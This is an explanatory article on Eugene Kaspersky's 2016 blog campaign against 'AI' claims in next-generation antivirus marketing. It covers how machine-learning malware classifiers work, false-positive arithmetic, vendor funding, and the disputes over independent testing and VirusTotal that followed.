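# Eugene Kaspersky's criticism of "artificial intelligence" claims in cybersecurity marketing

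## Antivirus, machine learning and the new security vendors before 2016

Eugene Kaspersky co-founded Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, in 1997 and is its chief executive. In 2016 he wrote a series of blog posts arguing that real artificial intelligence (AI) did not exist and that a group of younger security companies were selling ordinary machine learning as AI. Machine learning builds a program's decision rule from examples instead of having a person write the rule by hand.

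Kaspersky was writing about competitors of Kaspersky Lab, which reported more than 400 million users in 2015. Some of the younger companies were urging businesses to replace the kind of product Kaspersky Lab sold. In his May 2016 post *Darwinism in IT Security*, Kaspersky attacked vendors who announce "magic panaceas" and then described the products his own company was about to launch.

### Signatures, heuristics and behaviour

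The oldest way to recognise malware (software written to do harm) is the signature, a stored pattern that identifies a known malicious file. The pattern may be a fragment of the file's code or a hash, a short value calculated from the file's entire contents. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a hash signature hardly ever flags a harmless file. But as Kaspersky Lab's *Machine Learning and Human Expertise* explains, an attacker can change the hash by adding a single byte to the end of the file, and the signature then no longer matches.

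Heuristics are rules of thumb about what malware tends to look like or do. Analysts used to write them by hand. An antivirus product can also run a suspect file in an emulator, a simulated computer, and compare the log of its commands with sequences typical of a malware family. Kaspersky Lab gives the example of a program that downloads a file from a malicious link, saves it and starts it. The company estimates that there are at most ten ways to program the download and five ways to start the file, so an attacker who keeps rewriting the program soon runs out of variations. The attacker can still stall the emulator, for instance with long delays.

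Behavioural detection counters that trick by watching the program on the real machine. The product records suspicious actions until it has enough evidence, then stops the program and reverses its changes. The drawback is that the malware has already started running. Kaspersky Lab calls its own version "impossible to fool", although its chief executive objects to similar claims in other companies' marketing.

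All of this once depended on people reading code. In 1995 Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues at IBM reported in *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses* that human experts were barely keeping up with about three new viruses a day. Kaspersky Lab first published a daily count of new malicious files in 2011, when it was 70,000, according to CIO Africa's *Kaspersky Lab detects 360,000 new malicious files daily*. By 2014 the count was 325,000, out of 1.6 million files that arrived each day for checking, according to Kaspersky Lab (2014). At five minutes per file, an analyst could check 96 in an eight-hour day, so checking all 1.6 million by hand would have taken more than 16,000 analysts.

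Those numbers are counts of files, and a great many of the files are near-copies. Attackers had set up servers to produce slightly altered versions of the same program because small changes are enough to evade signatures. Kaspersky Lab (2015) reported that the daily count had fallen to 310,000, which was still far more than people could read.

### How a malware classifier works

Alexey Malanov of Kaspersky Lab built a toy classifier in *How machine learning works, simplified* (2016). Its job is to tell English from gibberish, which stand in for clean and malicious files. Malanov counted how often each letter follows each other letter in the first fifth of *Gone with the Wind*. The pair "he" occurs 11,460 times and "wc" once. To score a new line of n characters, the program looks up the count F for each successive pair, multiplies the counts and takes a root, so that long and short lines are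 comparable:

score = (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ₋₁)^(1/(n−1))

Three sentences by Terry Pratchett scored between 1,601 and 2,460, while three lines of gibberish scored between 9 and 43. Scoring more examples of both gives a threshold, here about 500, without anyone having to write a rule about "wc". The program treats anything below the threshold as malicious. It therefore wrongly flags "Visit Reykjavik", which scores 101. In a security product, this kind of mistake is called a false positive, a harmless file flagged as malicious.

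A working product follows the same steps with more data. *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (Saxe and Berlin, 2015) describes one such system in enough detail to follow the steps. The system belonged to Saxe and Berlin's employer, Invincea, one of the younger security companies.

Saxe and Berlin began with 350,016 malicious and 81,910 harmless files, labelled using VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through about 55 antivirus engines. They counted a file as malware if at least 30% of the engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. The new model's definition of malware therefore came from the older products. Discarding the disputed files also removed many of the hard cases from the test, which probably inflated the result somewhat.

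Next, Saxe and Berlin turned each file into features, which are properties that a program can measure. They used the distribution of byte values together with the randomness of the surrounding bytes, the Windows functions the program calls, its text strings, and header fields such as the compilation date. They reduced these to 1,024 numbers per file. *RawMal-TF* (2025) describes a standard feature set that still consists of headers, byte histograms, strings and imported functions, plus the properties of a file's sections. However, Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, report good results from models that work directly on the raw bytes.

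Invincea's model was a neural network, a stack of layers containing adjustable numbers called weights. To fit the model to the labels, the training program scores a batch of files, measures how far the scores are from the labels, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The finished network gives any file a score between 0 and 1, and the vendor picks the threshold above which the product raises an alarm. On files held back from training, Saxe and Berlin's network caught 95% of the malware while flagging 0.1% of the harmless files. Kaspersky Lab in 2016 preferred large sets of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features.

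### Why false positives matter

A lower threshold catches more malware and flags more harmless files. Take a hypothetical business with 100,000 clean files on its computers. A product with a 1% false-positive rate will raise 1,000 false alarms there. Now suppose that the same computers also hold 100 malicious files and that the product catches 95 of them. The staff see 1,095 alarms, and the chance that any one of them is real follows from Bayes' rule, which here comes down to simple division:

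real alarms ÷ all alarms = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of real alarms rises to only about half, because clean files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Saxe and Berlin corrected for this imbalance in Invincea's product, which adjusts each file's score for how much malware the customer's network is likely to contain.

Some false alarms do more than waste time, because a product that acts on its own verdicts may delete a driver that the operating system needs. In *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, Kaspersky Lab warns that even one false positive in a million clean files can have serious consequences. Early classifiers had much higher false positive rates. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*, a 2001 Columbia University study by Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, the best model caught 97.76% of malicious programs it had not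 seen before, against 33.96% for a signature scanner built for comparison. But the model also flagged 6.01% of the harmless programs, which would mean 6,010 false alarms in the hypothetical business above, while the scanner flagged none.

Saxe and Berlin give this as the reason the industry long preferred signatures and hand-written rules. It also explains why a detection rate alone is of little use to a buyer. According to its *Spotlight on security*, the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives has included false positives in its public tests since August 2008, so that a vendor cannot win by flagging everything.

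### Kaspersky Lab's own use of machine learning

*Laziness, Cybersecurity, and Machine Learning*, a September 2016 post by Kaspersky, gives the company's own account of this history. In the early 2000s, he writes, he programmed a robot that examined incoming malware samples and sorted them into folders. By his own distinction this was automation, because the robot followed precise instructions. He dates machine learning in the company's products to the mid-2000s and lists filters for spam and phishing sites among its uses.

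By the same account, the company created the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN) in about 2006. KSN is a cloud system in which customers' computers send data about suspicious files and events to the company's servers, which do the heavy analysis and send back a verdict. Its Astraea component has searched this data for unknown threats since 2009, and by 2016 it was processing more than a billion events a day. Kaspersky says that algorithms "powered by machine learning" analysed 99.9% of the threats, and that a new detection reached customers on average ten minutes after a protected computer first showed suspicious behaviour.

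Outsiders cannot check most of this, and the company's own documents do not quite agree on the dates. A 2021 edition of *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* claims "almost a decade's worth of experience" with these methods, which would put the start around 2012, unless the sentence is left over from an older edition. Malanov supports the mid-2000s, but adds that the first algorithms were not much more complex than the letter-pair toy example. Kaspersky Lab probably did start early, with simple algorithms.

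### The next-gen vendors

By 2015 several newer companies were selling what they called next-generation, or "next-gen", protection and presenting it as the successor to traditional antivirus. Fortune (2017) remarked on the "healthy dose of marketing brio" in the label.

The new vendors sold rather different products. CrowdStrike (2015) sold a small sensor that reports events on each computer to a cloud service, and said traditional antivirus was rapidly becoming less effective. Its undated *A Primer on Machine Learning in Endpoint Security* lists machine learning alongside signs of an attack in progress and human threat hunters. SentinelOne (2015) announced a funding round under a headline about displacing antivirus vendors. PYMNTS's *SentinelOne Fuels Anti-Virus Market Disruption With $25M Funding* quotes one of its investors, who called the product "both a replacement and upgrade". Saxe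 and Berlin at Invincea were more restrained, and expected neural networks to become one part of a layered defence.

Cylance, founded in 2012 by Stuart McClure, a former chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, made the strongest claims. When it launched its main product, CylancePROTECT, in February 2014, Cylance (2014) said that the software worked without signatures, heuristics or behavioural analysis, would defeat "unknown future attacks" and did not need continual updates. In another document, Cylance (2015) asked the industry to "Trust the Math". McClure told Fortune that "We can train computers to think just like human beings" (Hackett, 2015, *Cylance raises $42 million for AI-based security software*). In a blog post the same day, *42*, McClure (2015) announced that Cylance had "become the AI of AV" (antivirus).

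Cylance's technology was a classifier of the kind described above. According to its paper *Math Vs. Malware* (2014), the company collected hundreds of millions of files and sorted them into valid, malicious and unknown. It extracted features ranging from the file's size to the first jump in its code, trained dozens of models and discarded the weak ones. The finished model could run on the customer's own computer without a cloud connection, took milliseconds per file and gave a confidence score with its verdict. Cylance's main example was a 2014 attack through Microsoft Word, which it says its engine recognised without an update when only 4 of 51 antivirus engines did. This is a single case chosen by Cylance, but a good classifier should be able to catch files that nobody has catalogued, which a hash signature cannot do.

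The same documents undercut some of Cylance's larger promises. CylancePROTECT let administrators keep lists of allowed and blocked files, and its memory protection blocked "certain behaviors" common in attacks, although Cylance claimed that the product used no behavioural analysis. Cylance called its engine "future-proof" because it kept training on new data, but a model on a customer's computer does not benefit from that training until the vendor replaces it. In the launch announcement, Cylance claimed a detection rate above 95% but gave no false-positive rate. It also described the product as a complement to existing security software, which is a much smaller claim than saying it could replace that software.

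Cylance falsely claimed to be "the first company to apply artificial intelligence, algorithmic science and machine learning to cybersecurity". IBM had used machine learning to detect viruses some eighteen years earlier. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* (Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin, 1996) describes a neural network that IBM had already distributed to millions of PC users in its antivirus product. The network dealt only with boot-sector viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads first, but those caused nearly 90% of virus incidents at the time.

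None of this deterred investors. *Cybersecurity firm Cylance bags $20M in Series B round* (VCPost, 2014) reports that Cylance raised $15 million in 2013 and $20 million in early 2014. A $42 million round in July 2015 brought its total to $77 million. CrowdStrike's total had reached $156 million that month, and SentinelOne's was nearly $40 million by October. In June 2016 Cylance raised another $100 million, at a valuation of at least $1 billion. By then it had more than 1,000 customers, up from the roughly 200 companies the Orange County Business Journal had reported a year earlier. An investor from Citigroup's venture arm told Hackett (2016), in *This Mystery Investor Helped Push Cylance Into the 'Unicorn' Club*, that the firm "got excited about the idea of building AI-based anti-virus". McClure said it was the easiest fundraising round he had ever done.

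## Kaspersky's case against the "AI" label, 2016 to 2018

While Cylance was raising its $100 million, Kaspersky was attacking companies like it on his blog. He published three posts between 25 May and 7 June 2016 and two more that September, under the hashtag #ai_oil, a play on "snake oil". He did not name his targets in the text, so several of his charges are hard to check.

Kaspersky argued that real AI did not exist, that the technology sold as AI was old, that machine learning could not protect a computer by itself, and that the market had become a bubble. The argument about machine learning is the best, and it does not depend on how "AI" is defined.

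### What Kaspersky meant by real AI

In his 7 June post *Artificial Intelligence*, Kaspersky describes what a machine would need before he would call it AI. It would have to learn by itself, and use a confusing mass of data in many formats to adapt and make its own decisions in completely new situations. It would also need internal motivation and the ability to pass its intellectual advances on to its descendants. No security product of 2016 came close to meeting these requirements, and Kaspersky suggests asking anyone who sells one as AI how many Nobel Prizes they expect to win.

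His evidence is a survey of AI experts in a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The survey asked about human-level machine intelligence, and the experts put the chance of it at 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Kaspersky treats these as the odds of any AI existing, and concludes that "for now, AI does not exist". The experts agreed that machines did not yet match people, but they probably would not have agreed that AI, the subject they worked on, did not exist.

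Kaspersky also writes that machine learning is not AI because it is "just computer algorithms". Taken literally, this reasoning rules out AI on any computer. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, so a machine that met all of his criteria for AI would also be running algorithms.

Kaspersky told Newsweek in July 2016 that real AI would come eventually and that he hoped to die first. In the same interview he dismissed existing systems as algorithms that "can't change themselves", although a month earlier he had written of Kaspersky Lab's own systems that "the robots are always learning". He also changed his forecast. Kaspersky Lab (2017) announced a Reddit question session with him for 11 May, and there he said that he did not expect real AI this century, according to Silicon UK's *Eugene Kaspersky Rejects Russian Government Links, Champions Cybersecurity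 Skills*. A year earlier he had relied on a survey that gave a 90% chance of it by 2075.

A reader named Dan Butler objected to how Kaspersky used the term "AI" in a comment under the 9 September post. As Butler understood it, the term dated from the 1950s and included machine learning. He had an interest in the question because he worked for VoodooShield, a security vendor that used what he called "ML / AI".

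The document that gave the field its name supports calling a malware classifier AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed a study based on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, or any other feature of intelligence, could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included "neuron nets", the forerunners of the network in Invincea's product. Kaspersky could have found some support in the proposal too, because it also listed self-improvement as a topic and said that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself.

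Much of the dispute is about what "AI" means. Kaspersky and Butler agreed that the products contained machine learning, and neither thought anyone had built a machine with general intelligence. Alexey Malanov, Kaspersky's colleague, was clearer in Securelist's *Five myths about machine learning in cybersecurity*. He separated "strong" AI, which can think and understand itself, from "weak" AI, which can play chess or recognise images. Kaspersky Lab's *Machine learning* (2018) starts from the same distinction. The company later dropped its founder's usage altogether. In *AI under Attack*, its researchers Chistyakov and Andreev call machine learning a "key component" of AI. Kaspersky Lab (2024) claimed to have been building AI into its products for nearly two decades, a period that includes the years when Kaspersky was denying that AI existed.

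The dispute was also about what buyers thought they were getting. McClure had talked about training computers to think "just like human beings", which gave Kaspersky grounds to judge Cylance's product by that standard, and it plainly failed. In a survey by ESET, another established antivirus company, only 53% of IT decision-makers said that their organisations fully understood the difference between machine learning and AI, and 75% saw the technologies as a silver bullet for security. ESET had the same commercial interest as Kaspersky Lab, and one of its white papers also maintains that true AI does not yet exist. The survey suggests that the label could mislead people, but does not show how many bought a product because of it.

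### How old the technology was

Kaspersky next argued that even if the products really used machine learning, they were nothing new. In *The Artificial 'Artificial Intelligence' Bubble and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the 9 September post, he writes that machine learning was "first defined in 1959" and flourished in the 1990s. He was right about the history. The date fits Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which found that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. IBM's boot-virus network and the Columbia study also predate Cylance by more than a decade.

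Butler reasonably answered that the algorithms had only recently become accurate enough to use in real products. Invincea's 2015 network flagged harmless files at about a sixtieth of the rate of the best model in the 2001 Columbia study, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different files. Kaspersky disregarded this large improvement when he compared the newcomers' technology to the steam engine.

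He then used his own company's workload to show how much machine learning had already achieved. At the start of the century, Kaspersky writes, the company analysed about 300 malicious programs a day. That number had since grown about a thousandfold, and the number of analysts fourfold. If the company began with A analysts, each had 300 ÷ A programs a day to deal with, and the later figure was:

300,000 ÷ 4A = 250 × (300 ÷ A)

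The load per analyst therefore rose 250-fold, whatever A was. "So how did we keep up?" Kaspersky asks. "Two words: machine learning."

He says in one place that this growth took ten years and in another that it began at the start of the century. Only the longer period fits the company's other numbers. In its slides, Kaspersky Lab (2019) reported 50 samples a day in 1998, 14,500 in 2008 and 380,000 in 2018, a 26-fold rise from 2008 to 2018. Sergey Novikov of Kaspersky Lab told ITWeb that in 2006 a new threat appeared every minute, or 1,440 a day. Kaspersky Lab (2016) reported 323,000 a day, about 224 times as many.

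The growth had also largely stopped before Kaspersky wrote. The daily count rose from 200,000 in 2012 to 315,000 in 2013, according to Kaspersky Lab, and then stayed close to that level for three years. Some of the earlier growth came from a recalculation that doubled the daily figure from 35,000 to 70,000, as Kaspersky explains in *Number of the Month* (2011). Still, a thousandfold increase is about right for the whole period since 2000.

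The 250-fold figure is decent evidence that the company automated its work, but not of how much of that automation was machine learning. Hash matching and hand-written rules also reduce analysts' work without any machine learning, as did Kaspersky's sorting robot. When Kaspersky explained the same achievement in 2011, he credited "automation!"

His 99.9% detection claim has the same problem, because he kept rewording it. In May 2016 Kaspersky credited "machine-learning robots" with detecting 99.9% of the new malware the company found. On 9 September he credited "automated systems", and on 26 September he credited algorithms "powered by machine learning". By the Reddit session, Silicon UK reports, the figure was 99.99% and he credited "self-learning systems".

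Kaspersky Lab later reported that Astraea, part of KSN, added 7.53% of the new malware in its cloud database in 2012 and 40.5% in December 2016. Other internal systems or human experts added the rest. These figures are only a partial check on the 99.9% figure. They don't contradict it, because Astraea was only one of the company's machine-learning systems, but they don't clearly explain how the other 60% or so of new entries were added in December 2016.

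Even if the 99.9% figure is exact, it covers only malware that the company detected, so a company whose product missed half of all attacks could still report it. The figure also gives a trivial copy of an old virus the same weight as a new espionage tool. The remaining 0.1% of 323,000 files a day is 323 files, slightly more than the entire daily intake at the start of the century. That is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's remark that analysts investigate only "the odd instance" by hand, although a figure of 99.99% would leave just 32.

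### Relying on one model

Despite the 99.9% figure, Kaspersky denied that machine learning is nearly enough by itself. In May he called it necessary but insufficient, and on 26 September he gave his reasons, starting with overfitting.

A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the thing it is supposed to recognise. In Kaspersky's example, mathematicians trained a model on many pictures of cows. It recognised cows at first, but recognised nothing when the mathematicians tried more complicated pictures. It had learned to recognise the green field the cows were grazing on. Testing the model on pictures held back from the original set would not have exposed the fault, because those had fields in them too.

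A malware classifier can go wrong in the same way. If most of its harmless training files came from a few large software companies, it might learn to recognise those companies and then flag a small firm's harmless program. More varied training data reduces the risk, so overfitting is mainly a reason to train carefully and a weaker reason to add a second method of detection.

Adaptive attackers are a more serious difficulty. Malanov writes in his Securelist article that faces will remain faces, but malware authors deliberately change their programs to get past the model, so the vendor has to keep teaching it and sometimes retrain it from scratch. *Machine Learning (In) Security*, an academic survey by Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, also treats this problem as a basic challenge for machine learning in security. The survey calls it concept drift, meaning that patterns a model learned from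 old data stop holding for new data.

Kaspersky concludes that a customer who has only the model has no protection against the new attack until the vendor corrects the model and sends out an update. A second method can cover that gap if the same trick does not defeat both. If two detectors each miss 5% of malware and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 0.25% (5% × 5%). Real detectors tend to miss some of the same files, so the gain is smaller. A product that acts on an alarm from either detector also has the false positives of both, which Kaspersky does not mention.

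He was especially critical of products that put the whole model on the customer's computer and left it there, for three reasons:

- A heavy model uses up memory and processing power.
- Without updates and new training material, the model goes out of date.
- An attacker who has the product can study it and work out how to get around it.

Kaspersky preferred to keep the heaviest models on the company's servers, in the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), with some protection on the user's computer in case the network failed.

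Whether the first two reasons hold depends on the product. Cylance said that its model needed only milliseconds per file, and a vendor can always send out a new model. The third reason is stronger, since an attacker with a copy of the product can try different versions of a malicious file until one gets through, but this is true of any antivirus program on public sale. Kaspersky also concedes that attackers were not yet doing this, because the new products had too few users to be worth the effort. He was predicting this weakness and had seen little of it. In the meantime, the products' small market share would have protected their customers.

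Malanov thought the model could not simply keep learning on the customer's computer, because an average computer encounters far too few malicious files to learn from, and the model might start to classify malware as clean.

Malanov also pointed out that malware families differ enormously in size. The ransomware family Shade had 30,000 samples, which is plenty for a model to generalise from. Other families have one or two, and someone attacking a single organisation may write just one program to do it. He said these small families "cannot be used to teach a model" and recommended older methods for them, such as hashes.

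This goes too far. As a critic replied under the article, a hash exists only after someone has found the file, which is too late if there is only one victim. Kaspersky Lab's own white paper on malware detection listed "rare attack detection" among the uses of machine learning. A narrower version of Malanov's point is correct. Once somebody has found a rare file, its hash will identify every exact copy, whereas adding one example to a training set of millions may not change how the model classifies the file.

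Even Butler, whose own product used machine learning, wrote that it should not be the primary means of detection. The case for multilayered protection is sound, but it was also a case for what Kaspersky Lab sold. In *What is HuMachine?* (2017), the company credited its products' effectiveness to "HuMachine Intelligence", its name for a combination of big data, machine learning and human analysts. The name was an odd choice for a company whose founder objected to impressive labels on ordinary machine learning. Kaspersky also compared experience in machine learning to vintage wine and claimed that whoever started earliest would have the more reliable protection. If that were true, IBM should have had the best antivirus product in 2016, because it started earlier.

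### Tests, profits and the bubble

In the May post, Kaspersky also accused the new vendors of avoiding independent tests, or of entering only selected ones and then misrepresenting the results. He wrote that they published their own tests instead, with "obscure or even blatantly false methodologies". It is fair to expect proper tests, and Cylance's launch announcement fell short of that standard because it gave a detection rate but no false-positive rate. But Kaspersky did not list which products had stayed out of which tests. He had also been more skeptical of tests in 2011, when he complained that "incompetent tests" were giving good marks to companies that copied other people's work.

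In *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3*, posted on 27 May 2016, Kaspersky accused some start-ups of copying other companies' verdicts and selling them as their own detection, while telling customers that traditional antivirus was obsolete. He called these start-ups parasites. He said they fetched the verdicts through an automated connection for unlimited lookups, which VirusTotal sells to subscribers alongside its free public scanner.

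Kaspersky reproduced passages from two marketing documents that describe such lookups, which makes this the best-documented accusation in the series. VirusTotal had already changed its rules on 4 May. Subscribers to the private connection now had to add their own scanner to the public service, and new scanners needed a certification or independent reviews. Two documents are weak evidence of a "whole ecosystem of parasites", and Kaspersky said he had many more examples but did not give them. His accusation also does not apply to Invincea, which needed VirusTotal's verdicts only to train its model and could then classify new files without an outside lookup.

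In September, Kaspersky wrote that "Not one significant 'AI'-cybersecurity venture has made a profit yet", without naming a company or citing any accounts. He could dismiss almost any counterexample as not "significant". Losses are also weak evidence of deceit, because investors often fund young companies to run at a loss while they grow.

Kaspersky's more serious accusation was that most Silicon Valley start-ups wanted to attract investors, sell at a price based on imagined future profits and leave the losses to somebody else. He illustrated this with a scene from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. He also wrote that "shell-startups" were attracting billions of dollars. By mid-2016, Cylance, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne had reported raising a combined total of about $370 million, so he must have had a much wider group in mind.

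Kaspersky predicted that experts would finally get to test the products, customers would realise they had been cheated, and investors would lose interest. Buyers would then reject honest work too, because they would take "machine learning" or "neural networks" to be more of the same. He cited the "AI winter" that followed the 1980s enthusiasm for AI start-ups as a precedent, and expected interest in promising technologies to stay low for many years. Honest machine-learning start-ups would suffer, while established vendors would continue to invest. He gave no date beyond "sooner or later", so a year without a crash would not disprove his forecast. Kaspersky (2017) republished the piece the following June on KDnuggets, a data-science site.

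Kaspersky did not always expect a collapse. In May he had predicted that the passion for AI would last a long time, "and that's good", because more competitors would make for a stronger winner. He said "a genuine super-technology" might upend the security market, and that he would applaud it if it did. He also warned readers against dismissing everything labelled AI.

On 26 September, less than three weeks after the bubble post, Kaspersky wrote that the best of the start-ups would build real expertise, add other kinds of protection and adopt properly tested technologies. Their products would then be multilayered, much like Kaspersky Lab's.

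## How rivals, testers and investors responded

No next-gen vendor seems to have answered Kaspersky by name, and he had not named any of them. The direct replies were two readers' comments, one by Dan Butler under the bubble post and a longer, anonymous one under Alexey Malanov's "Five myths" article. Meanwhile, Cylance, CrowdStrike and others were fighting established vendors and testing laboratories over some of the same questions. Most of those disputes would probably have happened without Kaspersky.

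Cylance came closest to a reply. In a November 2016 blog post, *From Finland to Israel to Silicon Valley*, it complained that nearly every major antivirus company had attacked it by name. It declined to name them, and the post's title does not mention Moscow, where Kaspersky's company is based. Cylance accused these companies of profiting "wildly off the status quo" while customers lost money. Kaspersky had mocked this kind of story that May, in *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 2*, as a script about greedy old-timers with a monopoly.

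Cylance also denied that the older vendors had always used AI and machine learning, "at least by any modern-day definition of AI". But IBM had distributed a neural network in its antivirus product in the 1990s, and Andy Patel of the Finnish vendor F-Secure said in SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars* that his company had put its first machine-learning system into use in 2006. Cylance could be right only if "AI" meant something more than these systems. Kaspersky had also relied on a stricter definition of AI when he argued against companies like Cylance.

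### The case for putting the model on the customer's computer

The next-gen vendors' best argument was about where older vendors used machine learning. SecurityWeek's *Machine Learning CrowdStrike Joins VirusTotal* explains that older vendors kept it mostly in their own laboratories, while next-gen vendors ran the trained model on the customer's machine. One unnamed vendor said older vendors kept it in the laboratory because machine learning still needed some human oversight.

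Whether detection happens in a laboratory or on the customer's computer matters most to the first victim of a new attack. A laboratory has to receive a malicious file, or at least a report of what it does, before it can send out a detection. Kaspersky said this took ten minutes on average from the first suspicious behaviour. A model on the customer's computer, such as Cylance's, can score a new file immediately, before it runs.

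The anonymous critic under Malanov's article on Securelist made the same argument and added some others. The critic wrote that the age of the algorithms was irrelevant, because the hardware and well-sorted data needed for such a model were recent. A model could also learn what different malware families have in common, and would not need many examples of each. Finally, a vendor could build multilayered protection entirely from machine learning, using one model to assess files and another to assess behaviour. This is a good answer to Kaspersky, because his argument for several layers was not really an argument for the older methods.

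The critic was too generous to the start-ups in denying that any of them had said its model would need no maintenance. When Cylance launched its product, it claimed that the product did not need continual updates. Another reader suspected that someone at Cylance had written the critic's comment, but offered no evidence.

Malanov replied that Kaspersky Lab had used machine learning for more than ten years to create antivirus records that could match files on a customer's computer even if the laboratory had never seen them. Similarly, Patel said F-Secure used machine learning to produce "logic bundles" that judged a file's structure or behaviour and reached customers through regular updates. So the older products did use the results of machine learning on the customer's machine, though they relied on the laboratory much more than Cylance did.

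Ryan Permeh, Cylance's co-founder and chief scientist, objected to the layers themselves. In *What it Really Means to Be Next-Gen* (2016), he wrote that each extra layer slows the computer, gives attackers more code to attack and adds another part that can fail. He compared the older products to a medieval knight whose armour kept getting less flexible. These drawbacks are real, and Kaspersky said little about them.

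But Cylance's product also had multiple layers of protection. In June 2016, Cylance accused a rival of rigging a comparison by switching off CylancePROTECT's memory protection and script control (Cylance, 2016). If switching them off affected the results, the AI model did not provide all of the product's protection.

### ESET's campaign

ESET, another established vendor, ran a similar campaign in 2018. In *Is the AI hype putting businesses at risk?*, it defined AI as machines carrying out tasks "without pre-programming or training". This standard is even odder than Kaspersky's, because people also need training.

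ESET also tried to show mathematically that a model could not do what next-gen vendors promised. It cited Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. ESET inferred that no machine can always tell in advance whether an unknown file will misbehave, so a vendor who claims to label every file before it runs would have to block a huge number of undecidable files and flood its customers with false positives.

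Turing's proof rules out a perfect detector, but it doesn't imply large numbers of false positives, because it doesn't establish how many files on an ordinary office computer are hard to judge. The proof also limits ESET's own products in the same way. A classifier gives a score and is sometimes wrong, and its error rate has to be measured.

The campaign's main evidence was a survey that the research company OnePoll carried out for ESET. It asked 900 IT decision-makers for their views, and ESET's *Three quarters of IT decision makers believe AI is the 'silver bullet'* (2018) took its headline from the combined result. The answers varied by country:

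| | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| AI and machine learning are the silver bullet for security | 82% | 67% | 66% |
| Discussions of AI and machine learning are just hype | 65% | 53% | 40% |
| Our endpoint product uses machine learning | 87% | 78% | 89% |

Among the Americans, 82% agreed that AI would solve their security problems and 65% agreed that talk about it was just hype, so at least 47% (82 + 65 − 100) agreed with both. ESET took this as a sign of confusion. It could also mean that many people agreed with whatever statement they were shown, in which case the 75% in the headline is too high. The Americans also made up more than half of the sample, and weighting the three countries equally would lower the figure to about 72%.

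The last row is more useful because it shows that by 2018 most of these buyers believed they already had machine learning, which suggests that it no longer set the newcomers apart. ESET's chief technology officer, Juraj Malcho, said the company had used machine learning since 1995. According to iGuRu's *Machine Learning Better Future in Security or Chaos* (2019), ESET released a second report from the same research around the time of the Mobile World Congress trade show.

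### The fight over testing

Malanov ended his reply to the anonymous critic by writing that they could argue all day about what next-gen vendors claimed, but that he preferred independent tests, which he said the start-ups avoided.

For their *Real-World Protection Test* (2016), which they funded themselves, the laboratories AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas tried to buy CylancePROTECT through two dealers, one in Italy and one in Austria. Neither dealer could get a licence, but a third party eventually gave the laboratories access. The laboratories wrote that many self-described next-generation products seemed to avoid tests so that they could keep attracting users with "unproven marketing claims".

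Testers compared Cylance's product with Kaspersky Lab's in January and February 2016. Kaspersky Lab's product stopped 98% of 110 pieces of malware then circulating, and Cylance's stopped 92%. The gap is only about seven files, so chance may account for some of it. Cylance's product also blocked one of 100 harmless programs, while Kaspersky Lab's blocked none, but 100 programs are far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

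The other part of the test used 40 exploits, attacks that use a flaw in legitimate software to get hostile code running. A product earned 5 points if it stopped the attack before any such code ran, 4 if some code ran but the final malware did not start, and 0 otherwise. Kaspersky Lab's product stopped 32 attacks early and 7 late, while Cylance's stopped 10 early and 19 late:

Kaspersky Lab: (32 × 5 + 7 × 4) ÷ (40 × 5) = 188 ÷ 200 = 94%

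Cylance: (10 × 5 + 19 × 4) ÷ (40 × 5) = 126 ÷ 200 = 63%

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. An exploit can run in memory without leaving a file for a classifier to score, so the result also supports Kaspersky's argument for other kinds of protection.

VirusTotal changed its rules next, in May 2016. Its *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) required vendors to contribute a scanner if they wanted other vendors' results, and told them not to copy each other's signatures without doing their own checks. It also told them not to use the service to compare products, because a scanner on VirusTotal may lack features of the full product. Cylance's boast that only 4 of 51 engines had caught its 2014 example looks like such a comparison.

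Opinions mostly followed commercial interests. Scott Gainey of SentinelOne told Silicon UK, in *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security's 'Old Guard' And New Generation*, that VirusTotal's policy change seemed intended to hurt next-gen companies. Raimund Genes of Trend Micro, an established vendor, endorsed the change in *All in for security*. Anup Ghosh, the chief executive of Invincea, was the exception. He told SecurityWeek that some next-gen companies were "leeching off the IP of VirusTotal" while disparaging the vendors who supplied it. Because Ghosh ran a next-gen company himself, his comment supports Kaspersky's accusation about parasites better than the two marketing documents Kaspersky had found.

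The newcomers had some reason to distrust the testing arrangements. The reviews that VirusTotal now asked for had to follow the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose leaders all came from older vendors. SentinelOne also had a reasonable objection to many tests. Some malware does nothing when it detects a test machine, so a product that looks for bad behaviour will not flag it, while one that has the malware's signature will.

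Even so, within just over three months of the change, CrowdStrike, Invincea, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks had taken steps to comply. CrowdStrike also entered a test by the laboratory SE Labs in July and caught all the malware with no false positives, according to SecurityWeek. In September Kaspersky was still writing as if these products had yet to be properly tested.

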